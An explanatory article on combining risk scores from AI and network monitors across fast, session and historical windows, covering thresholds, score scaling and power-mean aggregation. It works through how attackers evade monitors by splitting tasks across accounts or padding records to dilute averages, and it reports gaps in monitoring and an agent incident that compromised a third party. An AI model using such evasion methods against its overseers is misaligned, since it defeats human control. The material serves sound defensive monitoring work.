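# Combining risk scores from several monitors and time windows

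## What monitors report and what a combined score must decide

Operators of AI models, online services and computer networks use automatic monitors to look for misuse and malfunction. A monitor is a program, model or probe that reads activity and gives it a risk score, which is higher when the activity looks more suspicious. A large operator may run some monitors over the last few seconds of activity, some over a whole conversation and some over months of records. This produces several scores for the same user or the same AI agent (a language model that works in a loop and calls tools such as a web browser or a command line). An aggregation rule is a function that turns those scores into one score or one alarm. The result determines which cases a human reviews, and sometimes whether software stops the agent before any human review.

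### Kinds of monitor

The most flexible monitor is a prompted language model. The operator gives the model a transcript and written instructions, and asks how suspicious the transcript is. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use such models to monitor the agents that do their internal work. After an agent has acted, the monitor flags suspicious activity in the transcripts, and human reviewers examine what it flagged. The drawback is that these monitors are expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

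Their cheaper alternative is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. On requests for help with cyberattacks, this Google DeepMind team's best probes did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, but the team reduced this problem by changing how the probe combines its token scores.

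Network security has two older kinds of monitor. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* distinguishes signature-based detection, which looks for known bad patterns, from anomaly-based detection, which looks for departures from a model of good traffic. A signature is a fixed rule, and its score is usually 0 or 1. An anomaly detector compares new activity with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour, and its score measures distance from that baseline. A large distance doesn't always mean harm. For example, an accountant who moves to the engineering team in March will look anomalous then, even if they do nothing harmful.

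*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what part of the record it sees, how often it scores, and the function that produces the score. Two monitors built on the same language model can therefore behave quite differently. Scales also vary. Scores in that paper run from 1 to 10, and each is the mean of several samples from the monitor, while *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) scores each request from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of harm, and it may mean something different from a probe than from a language model.

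### Thresholds and errors

A score triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless sessions and 20 harmful ones, and a threshold of 0.7 flags 50 of the harmless sessions and 16 of the harmful ones. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is 50/1,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, is 16/20, or 80%. The four missed harmful sessions are false negatives. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 16/66, or about 24%. Of these measures, only precision depends on how rare harm is. For that reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the popular F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%.

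If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the monitor might flag 19 of the harmful sessions and 150 of the harmless ones. Recall would rise to 95%, the false-positive rate would triple to 15%, and precision would fall to about 11%. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a trade-off curve called the ROC curve. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The US standards agency NIST (2003) gave testers of intrusion detection systems a warning that still applies: they must measure detection and false alarms at the same configuration, because an operator can tune the same system to catch more attacks or to raise fewer false alarms.

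An aggregation rule is useful only if it raises this curve, at least in the range where the operator works. A rule that only raises every score will catch more attacks, but lowering the threshold would catch the same attacks and produce the same extra false alarms.

Deciding how many false alarms to accept means weighing them against the alternatives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which it went on refining, because the alternative was to delay general access. A false-positive rate also needs a unit, and Brown and colleagues give theirs per session. If a session has a hundred messages, reviewing five per cent of sessions is a very different workload from reviewing five per cent of messages.

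### Why operators run several monitors over several windows

One reason to use several monitors is that they miss different things. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside something it reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injection. These results support choosing monitors well at least as much as using many of them, since mixing a near-random score into a very good one mostly adds noise.

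The other reason is time. The fast window covers the last few tokens or actions, the session window covers one whole conversation or agent run, and the historical window covers everything the operator keeps about an account over days or months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deployed system that has all three:

- **Fast.** In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers watch the model's internal activations while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has decided whether to block the answer or let it continue.
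- **Session.** A misalignment monitor reviews the agent's written reasoning together with its actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data without authorisation, and it can pause or end the conversation.
- **Historical.** Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. Repeated attempts at a prohibited task can count against an account.

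A short window can miss an attack entirely. The standard monitor that Brown and colleagues tested caught essentially every attack that stayed within one agent's context, at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. They also built an attack that splits a hacking task among many accounts, so that each transcript looks like ordinary engineering. The monitor caught this attack only 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates. *Magnet* (2026) reports the same weakness for a harmful goal spread over several sessions.

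AI companies have changed their data policies for this reason. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs of its most capable models, with exceptions for some organisations. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Any single attempt may look unremarkable, and the company can see the repetition only by analysing the requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a newer arrangement, in which business customers can store the data themselves while automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. OpenAI is trying to solve the same problem. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers who allow no data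 retention evaluate each interaction individually.

By contrast, a long window's answer can come too late. In each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the execution of the attacker's goal. The median stretch was 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injections. A nightly review of accounts would find an injection that steals data only after the data had been taken.

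Sometimes a window has no score, and an aggregation rule that fills the gap with a zero treats unmonitored activity as safe. OpenAI notes that some requests to its programming interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its misalignment monitor can check them one at a time but cannot join them into a full run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes worse gaps. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. At OpenAI, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents compromised a third party's systems.

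### Three jobs for one formula

Multiple scores can arise in three different ways, though people often use a single formula, such as an average, to combine them in every case.

The first job is to combine scores over time inside one window. A probe may produce a score for every token of a prompt, and Kramár and colleagues have to reduce these scores to one number before comparing it with a threshold. There can be anywhere from ten to a hundred thousand scores, and neighbouring ones tend to be similar because they come from nearly the same text. A good rule should not raise an alarm just because a harmless document is long, but one bad paragraph in that document should still be detectable.

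Combining monitors that look at the same activity is a separate problem. There are only a few scores, and their number is fixed, but the monitors' mistakes may overlap. If two probes learned from the same examples, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent probes. OpenAI's misuse system sends a message to a slower reasoning model for judgement when any first-tier classifier flags it. Kramár and colleagues also use a language model as a second monitor after their probe, but consult it only when the probe's score is neither clearly low nor clearly high. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor had alone, though with wide error bars.

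The third job is to combine windows of different lengths. These windows are nested, so an action in the last minute also belongs to the current session and to the account's history, and a rule can easily count it three times. The scores also change at different rates, and the fast score may change a thousand times while the historical score stays the same. The account's history can also change how the system treats the current session, without a formula that adds the two scores. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses more, and the monitors get a wider context for high-risk users.

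### Masking and dilution

Masking occurs when other scores or a contaminated baseline hide a real signal in one score. A contaminated baseline already includes some of the attacker's behaviour as normal. Dilution is masking caused by mixing a harmful act with a lot of harmless activity, or by spreading it thinly.

Dilution can happen by accident, as when a harmful request takes up a few lines of a very long prompt and a probe that averages over the prompt misses it. An attacker can also cause it deliberately by padding the record. To imitate this, Pramod and colleagues built a harder version of their decomposition transcripts, in which each gap between two harmful requests had a 50% chance of receiving a harmless one. *Magnet* found that methods that compress a user's activity along a single dimension can similarly lose the relevant signal when the content is noisy.

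### Two cases

Two invented accounts show why the choice of rule matters. We assume all the scores are already on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| | Fast | Session | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, a sudden incident | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Case B, a slow campaign | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In case A, an agent on an account with months of ordinary programming work opened a file of passwords and began to upload it in its last few actions. Most of the session and nearly all of the account's history were harmless, which can mask the 0.90 score for those actions. In case B, someone has been making slightly odd requests for weeks. The activity is spread so thinly that no score is high in any window.

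A reviewer has time to check only one of them now. Urgency favours A, because if the fast monitor is right, the passwords will be gone in minutes, whereas B has been going on for weeks and can probably wait another hour. But a fast monitor produces scores all day, and on a large service harmless work will often produce a momentary 0.90. A middling score in all three windows might be rarer among harmless accounts, which would make it the stronger evidence. It might not be rarer, though, because the windows overlap and one lasting oddity, such as a customer who tests security systems for a living, could produce all three of B's scores.

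The reviewer cannot tell from the six numbers alone whether A or B should come first. They would also need to know how often each pattern turns up in harmless and harmful accounts, and how much damage an hour's delay would do in each case. An aggregation rule has built-in assumptions about these factors, whether or not its designer thought about them, and commonly used rules differ on which of the two to put first.

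## Putting scores from different monitors on one scale

The scores in Cases A and B already ran from 0 to 1, but real monitors rarely share a scale. Suppose a language-model judge gives an agent run 7 out of 10, an activation probe gives it a logit of −1, and an anomaly detector puts it at a distance of 120 from the baseline. (A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it can be any number, and −1 corresponds to a nominal probability of 27%.) The maximum is the detector's 120. The detector would supply the maximum on harmless days too, because distances of 20 or 30 are ordinary for it and the judge cannot go above 10. The other two monitors would have almost no effect on the alarm, and averaging the raw scores would hardly help.

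Kandanaarachchi (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory*, gives an example in which seven anomaly detectors scored the same 100 synthetic points. One detector's scores were much larger than the rest, while two others' scores stayed between 0 and 1. The detectors also ranked the points differently, and five of them ranked the first detector's top anomaly lower. Rescaling can fix only the difference in size. Most conversions keep each monitor's ranking of cases, apart from ties, so they won't improve a monitor that ranks cases badly.

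### One run under seven conversions

Here are invented scores for nine harmless runs, sorted for each monitor:

- Judge: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5
- Probe: −6, −5, −5, −4, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2
- Anomaly detector: 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25, 35, 210

The new run scores 7, −1 and 120. Nine runs are far too few for real use, but they keep the arithmetic short. Calculating the last two rows of the table also requires harmful examples, so those rows use invented curves.

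| Conversion | Judge | Probe | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7 | −1 | 120 |
| Min-max | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| Z-score | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Robust z-score | 2.7 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| Percentile | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| P-value (lower is more suspicious) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated probability | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The anomaly detector has by far the highest score of the monitors with robust z-scores and the lowest with ordinary ones. A maximum rule would therefore pick a different monitor depending on the type of z-score, a choice that many designers treat as routine.

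Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest harmless score and divides by the range of harmless scores, so it depends entirely on the two most extreme ones. The harmless run that scored 210 stretches the detector's range so much that a score of 120 lands near the middle, even though it is more than three times the next-highest harmless score. Scores above the harmless maximum scale to more than 1, and if the operator clips them, a judge's 7 and 10 both become 1.

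A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It uses every harmless score, but the run at 210 still distorts it, raising the detector's mean to 40 and its standard deviation to 64. Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, describe this as a general fault of methods that fit a normal curve to anomaly scores, because the long upper tail inflates both numbers and gives real outliers probabilities that are too low. They instead use estimates that extreme values barely affect, such as the median and the typical distance from the median. This improved the probabilities for outliers but made those for normal cases slightly worse in their worked example. They also pass the result through a curve that stops at 1. Without such a cap, a robust z-score of 11.5 will dominate any sum.

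A percentile is the share of harmless scores below the new one. It assumes nothing about the shape of the scores, but it discards distance, so a run just above every harmless score and a run far above them all get 100. A conformal p-value is nearly the same thing counted from the top. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

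where n is the number of harmless scores. One harmless run reached 120 on the anomaly detector, so p = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.20. This doesn't mean that the run has a 20% chance of being harmless. It means that an alarm at p ≤ 0.20 will go off for at most 20% of harmless runs.

That guarantee holds only if the monitor was not trained on the comparison runs and new harmless runs are exchangeable with them, which roughly means that they come from the same kind of traffic and that their order carries no information. A change in traffic can break the second condition. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) reports a test on product-inspection images with only four comparison scores, in which 34% of normal images with added noise received a p-value of 0.2 or less. With valid p-values, at most 20% would. An ordinary product update that changes how customers use an agent could also make a monitor's p-values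 too low. By contrast, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that harmful runs hidden among the comparison runs usually make p-values too high, which makes attacks harder to detect.

The remaining conversions need labelled harmful cases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability. In the table, the judge's curve sets the log-odds to the score minus 5, so a score of 7 gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than Platt scaling and gives every score on the same step the same probability. Röchner and colleagues point out that standard calibration can be poor for the rare class, which in monitoring is the harmful one. They mention a remedy from earlier work that draws several balanced samples, fits a curve to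 each and averages the results.

A calibrated probability is correct only for the proportion of harmful cases in the data used to calibrate it. The 0.88 comes from a set that was half harmful. If one run in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the same score implies a probability of about 0.7%. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on this proportion because it divides how common the score is among harmful runs by how common it is among harmless ones. For the judge it is about 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2.0. This equals the fitted log-odds only because the training set was balanced, a condition that *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) also states. With an unbalanced set, the analyst subtracts the natural logarithm of the training odds from the fitted log-odds. The analyst can also fit a separate density curve to each group's scores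 and divide the harmful density by the harmless one, a method that *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) compares with logistic regression.

According to *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), each biometric matching program has its own score range, but a log-likelihood ratio means the same thing whichever program produced it. This makes it the best common scale for monitors if the operator has enough harmful examples and they resemble future attacks, but often neither is true. Converting each monitor's scores separately also doesn't account for mistakes that monitors share, which is a reason to fit several monitors jointly.

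### How much harmless data the tail needs

Operators set alarm thresholds in the range where few harmless cases score. With n harmless cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so nine cases cannot give a p-value below 0.1, and an alarm at 0.001 needs at least 999. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) concludes that the smallest p-value an analyst must resolve should determine the size of the harmless set. Reweighting that set to match shifted data roughly doubled the number of cases needed.

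A sample large enough to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate can still be too small to set it accurately. Out of 10,000 harmless cases, only ten lie above the threshold, so those ten alone determine its position, and another sample from the same traffic would give a different one. If the operator uses the tenth-highest score, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the target rate requires about 100 harmless cases above the threshold, or about 100,000 in total.

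A z-score needs far fewer cases than a percentile because every case helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If harmless scores follow a normal curve, the 0.1% threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and about 6,600 cases give the same precision as 100,000 do for the percentile. For a 0.01% threshold, about 12,000 cases give the same precision as a million. But this depends on the normal curve being right in a region with almost no data to check it. If the scores instead follow an exponential curve, which has a longer tail, the same 3.09 rule flags 1.7% of harmless cases, seventeen times the target, and collecting more data doesn't reduce this error.

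As a compromise, Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can smooth the harmless scores into a continuous curve and read p-values from it. These p-values can be arbitrarily small, but the guarantee no longer holds for them.

Averaging percentiles also understates differences in the tail. Harmless traffic reaches the 99.9th percentile one-twentieth as often as the 98th, but the two enter the average as 0.999 and 0.98, which are almost equal. Taking the negative base-10 logarithm of their p-values, 0.001 and 0.02, gives 3 and 1.7, which keeps more of the difference.

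### What current systems do

The clearest comparison of these methods comes from intrusion detection. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built ProvFusion, which detects intrusions using a provenance graph, a map of which programs, files and network connections acted on one another. It gives each item three anomaly scores, based on its attributes, its place in the graph and how plausible its interactions are. It converts each score to a percentile against a day of harmless activity, combines the three percentiles in seven ways and raises an alarm if at least four of the seven combinations flag the item.

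The team then tried other conversions without changing the rest of the system. The data came from Transparent Computing (TC) and OpTC, two programmes of the US defence research agency DARPA in which testers staged attacks amid ordinary computer use.

| Conversion | TC attacks detected | TC false positives | OpTC attacks detected | OpTC false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 13 of 14 | 37 | 3 of 3 | 39 |
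| Min-max | 8 of 14 | 2,378 | 2 of 3 | 25 |
| Z-score | 5 of 14 | 27 | 0 of 3 | 19 |
| Robust scaling | 1 of 14 | 144 | 2 of 3 | 144 |

Min-max scaling converted one score at the 98th percentile to just 0.2, while z-scores and robust scaling converted some scores to values above 1,000. These results are strong evidence against careless scaling, but the comparison probably favoured percentiles because of how ProvFusion sets its thresholds. It sets each one at the highest combined score from the harmless day, so on a scale without an upper limit, a single extreme score can push the threshold too high for later scores to reach. Setting thresholds differently might reduce the advantage of percentiles.

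Yang and colleagues also tried setting thresholds from different days of harmless activity on one dataset. ProvFusion found all three attacks every time, while false positives ranged from 2 to 14. At least on that dataset, the choice of day seems to affect the number of false alarms to review more than it affects detection.

Z-scores suit a continuous stream because the software can update a running mean and standard deviation without keeping old scores. Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, use them this way for four detectors watching an industrial loom, calculating the mean and standard deviation over either the whole history or a rolling window. The full system reached an AUC of 0.995, against 0.977 for the best single detector. I think this is weak evidence about z-scores, because the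 team tried no other conversion and the stream of 260,000 events had only three anomalous episodes. Two of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.1, so they usually ranked anomalies below normal operation, and no rescaling of the kind described here could have corrected that ranking.

In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a language model reports the probability that a run deserves a flag. The researchers set the threshold where the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, instead of taking the probability at face value. This converts the score to a false positive rate at that one point only.

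### Do language models agree on what a 7 means?

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested whether scores from 16 language models need conversion when all the models use the same written scale. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 records. Each model scored the records for severity from 1 to 10, using a detailed rubric. Apollo compared these scores with reference labels from a more elaborate pipeline of several models, which were told what the failure was. It measured agreement in ranking (Spearman correlation, where 1 is perfect) and the average error in points.

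Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score severely and Claude models leniently, so a rule such as "review everything scored 7 or higher" would create a different review workload depending on the judge. Opus 4.8 had the best ranking of any single model, with a correlation of 0.90.

Two of Apollo's examples show why shifting each model's scores up or down isn't enough. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data, which had a reference severity of 8. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, which had a reference severity of 2. GPT-5.5 gave both cases a 7 and Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2, so no conversion of either model's scores alone can separate them.

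Averaging scores from different models helped more than averaging repeated scores from one model, because repetition cancels random variation but not the model's bias. The combination of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85 points, though Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them. Models from the same company often made similar errors, with error correlations as high as 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

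The main weakness, which Apollo Research acknowledges, is circularity, because language models also produced the reference labels. The team checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the labels in 99. Severity differs from the probability of harm, since a monitor can assign a high probability to a minor failure. Because Apollo chose which failures to insert, percentiles from this dataset would not apply to ordinary traffic.

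Editing a model's instructions can change the scale of its scores. In Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), removing the severity rubric raised the average error by 0.084 points and left the ranking almost unchanged. The effect is small, and the reference labels relied on a similar rubric, but the result is still a good reason to recompute the harmless comparison scores after every prompt change.

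A small set of shared examples can bring judges' scores closer together. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used 32 conversations with human ratings to align judges of how well a conversation went. Min-max matching widened the average gap between the judges' score distributions and the human one from 0.69 to 0.81, but matching the mean and standard deviation cut it to 0.48. That adjustment also brought the judges' scores closer together on conversations between people and AI systems. However, most of the judges were no better at picking the more successful conversation than a rule that always chose the shorter one.

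### Separate scales for windows and users

An operator should compare each score with harmless scores of the same kind. Suppose a monitor scores a harmless session 1,000 times and the operator keeps the highest score. Each score has a 0.1% chance of passing the 99.9th percentile of harmless scores, but if the scores are independent, the highest has a 63% chance. The operator should therefore compare the session's maximum with the maxima of other harmless sessions. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) does this in particle physics, taking the highest score over many regions of a detector before computing a p-value. It also makes the comparison separately within five energy ranges, which limits the false-positive rate in each range. An operator could likewise make separate comparisons for short and long sessions.

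Using a separate scale for every user is riskier. Suppose one customer's daily risk score averages 0.10 and another's averages 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If they score 0.20 and 0.60 today, their z-scores against their own histories are 2 and 0, so the customer with the much lower score looks more suspicious. That may be right if the second customer tests security systems for a living. But if the second customer has been misusing the service since signing up, the conversion hides the misuse.

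Individual histories are also short. An account with 200 past sessions can't produce a p-value below about 0.5%, so it could never trigger an alarm set at 0.1%. A safer design keeps two scores, one relative to the user's own past and one relative to all users or to a group doing similar work. The first can pick up a sudden change like case A, while the second still shows a persistent difference like case B.

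## Maximum, mean and the power means between them

Once all the scores are on one scale, the simplest ways to combine them are to take the maximum or the mean. These rules rank the two invented accounts differently. Case A, the sudden incident, scored 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10 in the fast, session and historical windows. Case B, the slow campaign, scored 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The maximum puts A first, by 0.90 to 0.55, while the mean puts B first, by 0.50 to 0.43. The maximum suits harm that raises one score a lot, and the mean suits harm that raises several scores a little.

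### One formula with an adjustable exponent

A power mean is an average with an exponent p, and it includes both rules:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of scores, s_i is the i-th score, and Σ means summing over all the scores. The exponent p is unrelated to p-values. The calculation raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. For case A with p = 2, the squares are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01, their average is 0.303, and its square root is 0.55.

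| | Mean (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Case B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. A larger p shrinks low scores much more than high ones. For example, 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35, but 0.3 to the tenth power is about 0.000006. If the highest of the n scores is s, the power mean lies between s/n^(1/p) and s. As p grows, n^(1/p) approaches 1, so the power mean approaches the maximum.

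Case B's combined score barely changes as p increases because its individual scores are nearly equal. Case A overtakes it at about p = 1.54, so the choice between p = 1 and p = 2 determines which account the reviewer opens first.

The exponent also determines how much each monitor can move the result. With the ordinary mean, a rise of 0.01 in any of case A's scores adds 0.0033. With p = 4, the same rise adds about 0.0075 when it is in the fast score and about 0.0003 when it is in the session score. The power mean with p = 4 gives the most influence to the highest score, even though nobody has judged the fast monitor to be the most reliable.

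Power means need scores of zero or more, which rules out some of the conversions in the previous section. A z-score of −3 means a session looks unusually harmless, but squaring it gives 9, the same as +3. Log-likelihood ratios have the same problem. P-values are never negative, but low values are the suspicious ones, and an average of p-values is not itself a valid p-value. Adding 0.5 to every score can change the order of cases when the exponent p is above 1, although multiplying every score by 10 does not.

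### One strong signal or many weak ones

To compare the rules fairly, an operator has to use the same false-positive rate for each. Suppose ten monitors watch the same session. In harmless sessions, their scores are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless sessions.

Under the maximum rule, a session raises no alarm only if all ten scores stay below the threshold t. This has probability Φ(t)^10, where Φ(t) is the chance that one standard normal score falls below t. Setting this probability to 0.99 gives Φ(t) = 0.99^(1/10) = 0.9990, so each monitor may cross the threshold in only about 0.1% of harmless sessions, and t is 3.09. A single monitor would need a threshold of only 2.33.

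The mean of ten independent scores varies less than any one of them. Its standard deviation is 1/√10, or 0.316, so its threshold is 2.33 × 0.316 = 0.74.

Now suppose that harmful activity raises one monitor's score by 3 and does not change the other nine. That monitor's scores then centre on 3, just below the threshold of 3.09, so it crosses the threshold 46% of the time. Chance crossings by the other nine raise the maximum's recall to 47%. The mean rises by only 0.3, which is less than its standard deviation, and reaches its threshold of 0.74 in just 8% of harmful sessions.

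If the harmful activity instead raises all ten scores by 1, each score has to be 2.09 standard deviations above its new centre to cross 3.09. Each score has a 1.8% chance of crossing, and the chance that at least one of the ten crosses is 17%. The mean also rises by 1, which is more than three of its standard deviations, so it crosses its threshold 80% of the time.

| Effect of the harmful activity | Maximum | Mean |
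|---|---|---|
| One monitor rises by 3 | 47% | 8% |
| Three monitors rise by 1.73 each | 25% | 25% |
| All ten monitors rise by 1 | 17% | 80% |

The middle row has the same total strength as the top one, measured as the sum of the squared rises. With ten monitors of this kind, the two rules perform equally well when about three of the monitors respond.

The mean's 80% recall is the best any rule could achieve against ten equal rises at this false-positive rate, but it depends heavily on the monitors being independent. If every pair of monitors has a correlation of 0.5, the mean's standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.74 and its threshold from 0.74 to 1.73, so recall drops from 80% to 16%. Apollo Research reported error correlations of up to 0.78 between judges from one company, which suggests that this problem arises in practice. Ten prompts to closely related models may work little better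 than two or three independent monitors.

Aggarwal's talk *Outlier Ensembles* (2013) also matched the maximum to cases with one strong reason for suspicion and the average to cases with many. Aggarwal favoured the maximum more than this arithmetic does. The talk argued that averages risk dilution, because most detectors may miss a difficult outlier and their irrelevant scores then dominate. A common objection to the maximum is that with many detectors, one will score high by chance. Aggarwal replied that this inflation affects every case alike and so leaves the ranking sound.

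That reply is only partly right. Every session in the calculation above has ten monitors, so the inflation is the same on average, but the chance peaks still differ between sessions and push some harmless sessions above harmful ones. An operator who knew to watch only the affected monitor would catch 75% of the one-signal attacks, compared with 47% using the maximum. The reply also fails when cases have different numbers of scores, as short and long sessions do. *DCSO* (2019), a paper on choosing detectors case by case, gives a more cautious summary of Aggarwal's findings, in which averaging brings limited improvement, while maximising is riskier but may gain more.

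### How much padding hides a signal

An attacker who can add harmless activity can exploit an average. Suppose one window scores s and all the others score zero. Only one term in the sum is left, so the power mean simplifies:

M_p = ((1/n) s^p)^(1/p) = s / n^(1/p)

This falls below the threshold θ when n is greater than (s/θ)^p. For a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, s/θ is 1.8.

| Rule | (s/θ)^p | Windows that hide the signal |
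|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | 2 |
| p = 2 | 3.24 | 4 |
| p = 4 | 10.5 | 11 |
| p = 10 | 357.05 | 358 |
| Maximum | no limit | never |

The counts include the harmful window, so adding one harmless window is enough to bring the mean below the threshold. Each increase of 1 in p multiplies the number of windows the attacker needs by 1.8. An operator who expects runs of up to 10,000 windows would need p = 16 to keep the power mean above the threshold in this example.

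Real harmless windows seldom score zero. If they score 0.4, the attacker needs 6 of them to bring the mean below the alarm threshold and 18 to do the same with p = 4. Nonzero scores make padding a little harder, but they also leave ordinary sessions closer to the threshold, so the operator may have to raise it.

Percentiles make this problem much worse. By construction, harmless percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the power mean of a long harmless session settles near 0.50 for p = 1, 0.67 for p = 4 and 0.79 for p = 10. A threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly every long session at p = 4. Suppose the operator uses p = 10 and raises the threshold to 0.85. A session of only nine windows then typically goes unflagged even if one window has a percentile of 1, because the harmless windows contribute so much to the sum. A power mean resists padding better on a scale where ordinary activity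 scores close to zero, such as the negative logarithm of the p-value.

Padding never weakens the maximum as long as the threshold stays fixed. But with 1,000 independent normal scores instead of ten, the operator has to raise the maximum's threshold from 3.09 to 4.26 to keep false alarms at 1% of sessions. Its recall for a single rise of 3 then falls from 47% to 11%. The mean's recall is lower still, at about 1%. So if the operator sets stricter thresholds for longer sessions, padding weakens the maximum too, though far more slowly than the mean. An operator who keeps one threshold for all lengths avoids this loss but gets more false alarms on long sessions. The same trade-off applies to Kramár and colleagues' probes over the tokens of a single prompt.

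### When one score stays high

The maximum can also mask a rise in risk. Suppose a faulty monitor reports 0.95 for everything, while the two working monitors report 0.10. If one of the working monitors then jumps to 0.90 because an agent has started copying passwords, the maximum stays at 0.95. The mean rises from 0.38 to 0.65, and the power mean with p = 4 rises from 0.72 to 0.84.

An operator whose alarm threshold is 0.8 will at least notice that the alarm never stops. Raising the threshold to 0.96 to silence it is dangerous, because a score of 0.90 from a working monitor can then no longer trigger the alarm.

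This can happen even when no monitor is faulty. The customer who tests security systems for a living may have a historical score of 0.80 every day, and a maximum over the three windows would then hide any change in the fast or session score that stays below 0.80. Comparing each score with that customer's own past would expose the change, but has the drawbacks described in the previous section. A separate threshold for each monitor is simpler, and the operator can switch off or retune a faulty monitor without touching the others.

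The maximum also ignores agreement between scores. Scores of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10 give the same result as 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, although most reviewers would want to see the second set first. A power mean with p = 4 gives 0.68 for the first set and 0.89 for the second.

### Top scores, softmax weights and votes

Several other rules fall between the mean and the maximum. One, often called top-k, averages only the k highest scores. With k = 2, case A gets 0.60 and case B gets 0.525, so A ranks first. A similar rule in the software package *A Collection of Outlier Ensemble Algorithms* aggregates only the values above the mean.

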